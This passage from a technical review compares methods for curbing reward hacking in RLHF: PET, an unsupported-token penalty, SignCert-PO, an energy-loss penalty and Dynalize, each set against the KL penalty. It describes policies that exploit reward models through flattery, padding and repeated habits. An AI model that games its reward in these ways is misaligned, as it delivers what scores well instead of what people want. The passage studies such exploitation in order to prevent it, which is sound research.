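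This result is weaker evidence against the KL penalty than against distance as a measure of harm. The best penalized and unpenalized policies were less than a point apart, and over two random seeds they averaged 40.5% and 41.4%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the PET policy 57.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues report one KL coefficient, 0.05, and no search over others, so better tuning might have closed the gap.

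The theorem also doesn't explain the success at 114 nats. It covers best-of-n policies, and a best-of-64 policy is at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance appears in only about one in 16,000 sets of 64 samples, so PET would rarely penalize it directly. The low scores PET learned for some odd responses must have carried over to many others in this experiment, but nothing guarantees that this will happen elsewhere.

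### Limiting unfamiliar tokens and fragile scores

Other methods keep the scores unchanged but adjust how much the policy learns from them. Dai and colleagues based one such method on their finding about implausible tokens. Their reward model keeps its original language output, so it learns to predict the text in its training data as well as score it. The method treats a token as unsupported if the reward model gives it a probability below one in 10,000.

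PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each point in a response. Dai and colleagues replace the critic's training target after an unsupported token with a fixed value below any real reward. The policy then learns to avoid such tokens, while supported tokens keep their usual estimates. The policy can raise a supported token's probability from 1% to 100% without penalty, whereas a KL penalty would subtract $4.6\beta$ from the reward. For an idealized version of the method, they prove that the policy keeps improving until it earns the highest proxy reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens.

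They tested the method with three proxy reward models, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The gold reward kept rising with all three proxies, while most of the alternatives over-optimized. They ran the KL baseline at several coefficients, and its gold reward began to fall at shorter distances from the initial model than the new method reached. They still kept a KL term in the published algorithm because they considered the method compatible with a KL penalty. A separate test used GPT-4o as the judge and included no run with a KL penalty. In that test, their policy beat the initial model 57.5% of the time halfway through training and 61.5% at the end, while ordinary PPO's win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8%.

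Checking tokens one at a time misses unusual combinations. Ten tokens that each have a one-in-1,000 chance all count as supported, although the whole sequence has a chance of one in $10^{30}$. Flattery and padding also pass the check if they appear in the reward model's training data. A KL penalty would at least reduce the reward for the unusual sequence.

Ono and colleagues look for fragile scores instead of unfamiliar text. Their method, SignCert-PO, is the one that reduces the weight of responses whose scores could easily cross the average for their prompt. The reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features $h$. If $A$ is a response's score minus the average for its prompt, and $\bar h$ is the average feature vector, the smallest change to the last layer's weights that flips the sign of $A$ has size

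$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

The method multiplies each response's effect on the policy by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that it resets for every batch. Suppose two responses both score 1 point above average, but the first has features at a distance of 2 from the average and the second at a distance of 10. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ their weights are 0.6 and −1. Training then raises the first response's probability at 60% of the usual strength and lowers the second's as if it had scored 1 point below average.

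$\Delta$ can overstate how stable a score is, because a change to the whole reward model could flip the sign more easily than a change to the last layer. It still ranked responses usefully, with a correlation of 0.72 between $\Delta$ and how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole model. But a stable score can be wrong, since a reward model that strongly and consistently favors long answers could give a padded answer a large $\Delta$.

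Ono and colleagues also reimplemented the unsupported-token method from its description and compared it with their own method. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a gold model.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary training | Unsupported-token penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
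| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

The unsupported-token penalty did best on one task but much worse than ordinary training on two others. Those two results come from single runs, and a faithful implementation of the penalty might have done better. SignCert-PO led on the other five, though only narrowly on the largest summarization model.

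Ono and colleagues kept the KL penalty in SignCert-PO, which still collapsed at a coefficient of 0.001. On Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO beat ordinary training at 0.005 and 0.01. They used the gold model to choose settings for every method, which real projects can't do. Stopping the ordinary run early wouldn't have closed the gap, because even its peak gold reward, at around 100 nats, was below SignCert-PO's final level. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap, though. On the same task and model size, Ackermann and colleagues reached 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty and a fixed reference. Their data and gold model labels came from a separate set-up, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

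### Penalizing the signs of exploitation

Trainers can also penalize the symptoms of exploitation without knowing which scores are wrong. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, found one symptom inside the policy network. Each layer of a language model turns one list of numbers into another. They define a list's energy as the sum of its numbers' absolute values, so a layer that turns (3, −4) into (2, −3) loses 2 units. In the four models they trained, the energy lost in the final layer rose during reinforcement learning, most of all for responses that GPT-4 identified as exploits. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels in 97.5% of 200 sampled cases.

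Their method drops the KL penalty and maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \eta\,\left|\Delta E_{\text{initial}}(x) - \Delta E_{\text{policy}}(x)\right|$$

where $\Delta E$ is the energy lost in the final layer, averaged over a response's tokens, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is still a distance from the initial model, but it compares one number per response instead of the probabilities of its tokens. Many different responses can lose the same amount of energy, so the policy has more room to change.

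The theory behind the method is weak. Miao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. Up to a threshold, more energy loss lowers this limit, but lowering the limit doesn't mean that actual responses become less relevant. Above the threshold, more energy loss raises the limit. They also interpret the method as a way to preserve variety, but their proof assumes that each prompt determines a single response, while they sampled responses at random during training.

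The experiments are more convincing because this KL baseline had the widest published search of any method discussed here. For Llama3-8B, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to those from PPO with each KL coefficient. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| KL coefficient | General instructions: wins / losses | Summarization: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65% / 16% | 64% / 13% |
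| 0.001 | 56% / 17% | 63% / 15% |
| 0.01 | 51% / 20% | 61% / 16% |
| 0.1 | 58% / 18% | 57% / 18% |
| 0.5 | 60% / 17% | 63% / 14% |

The KL penalty did best at 0.01 on one task and 0.1 on the other, both well inside the range tested, so a larger or smaller coefficient would probably not have helped. Human evaluators also preferred the new method to PPO with a KL penalty, by 49% to 19% on general instructions and 51% to 20% on summarization. Its lead was smaller with Mistral-7B on prompts that test harmlessness, where it won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%. Miao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty prevented the late decline they saw in unpenalized runs, but they object that it limited how much the policy improved.

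Energy loss doesn't show what the policy is doing wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe the problem in words. In its method, Dynalize, the model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses and their scores every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits in the responses that scored above average for their prompts, and it can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller judge model checks every training response against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize removes penalties that the policy has stopped triggering.

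Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reply to counseling patients and to write short stories. Training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, even as the proxy reward rose. The final counseling score was 3.80 with Dynalize and 3.37 without it, and the final writing score was 60.5 with it and 54.8 without. Dynalize's peak score was also higher on both tasks, so stopping the ordinary runs at their best checkpoint wouldn't have matched it.

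The habits it found were often harmless in a single response. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". The habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. The share of the story model's reasoning that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

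Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. Both methods used the same loss, which included a KL regularizer from Kimi K2.5, so the comparison doesn't show how Dynalize would perform against a tuned penalty on distance from the starting model. Dynalize can penalize a behavior only after the policy has started doing it and the proposing model has detected it.

### What the KL penalty catches without knowing the error

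Finding and correcting errors may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues used their list of habits to build about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring response that had none of the habits with a response to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. The next policy trained against it exploited it too, mostly in different ways.

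The KL penalty doesn't require such a list. It uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to each response, so it works the same way whether the reward comes from a reward model, a judge or an incomplete set of tests. PET, the unsupported-token penalty and SignCert-PO rely on a trained reward model's parameters or data, so they couldn't be applied unchanged to a program that runs tests. Neither could other methods that target reward errors through the reward model. But gradient regularization needs only the policy's gradient, and chi-squared regularization needs only the same probabilities as the KL penalty.

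The "Okay" replies show both an advantage and a drawback of a penalty that doesn't depend on identifying the error. Suppose the reference begins one reply in 1,000 with "Okay" and the policy begins 60% of its replies that way. The log-ratio for that opening is $\ln 600$, or 6.4, so the KL penalty subtracts about $6.4\beta$ from the reward for each such reply, even if no one has noticed the habit. To match the amount Dynalize subtracts, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.08. At that value, the penalty would subtract just as much for a better opening that had also gone from one reply in 1,000 to 60%.

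Repetition across responses is also hard for a reward model to detect, because it usually scores one response at a time. A story about a galactic empire may deserve a high score, and correcting errors in individual scores wouldn't stop the policy from writing one for every prompt. The KL penalty does discourage this repetition, because the $-\log\pi$ term favors variety. How much variety remains depends on the coefficient and the form of the penalty, and the KL regularizer in Baldo's runs didn't prevent the collapse.

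The penalty also protects fluency, as it did in Ziegler and colleagues' story task. On a similar task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, Xu and colleagues' unpenalized PET policy averaged 96.1% on a measure of positive sentiment, compared with 92.0% for PPO with a KL penalty. That measure doesn't account for whether the reviews make sense or differ from one another, so we can't tell from it whether PET also protects fluency without the penalty.

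Adding the KL penalty to these methods doesn't always help. With PET's pessimistic reward model, adding the penalty at 0.05 lowered the win rate by almost 5 points, probably because the reward model already gave low scores to much of the text that the penalty discouraged.
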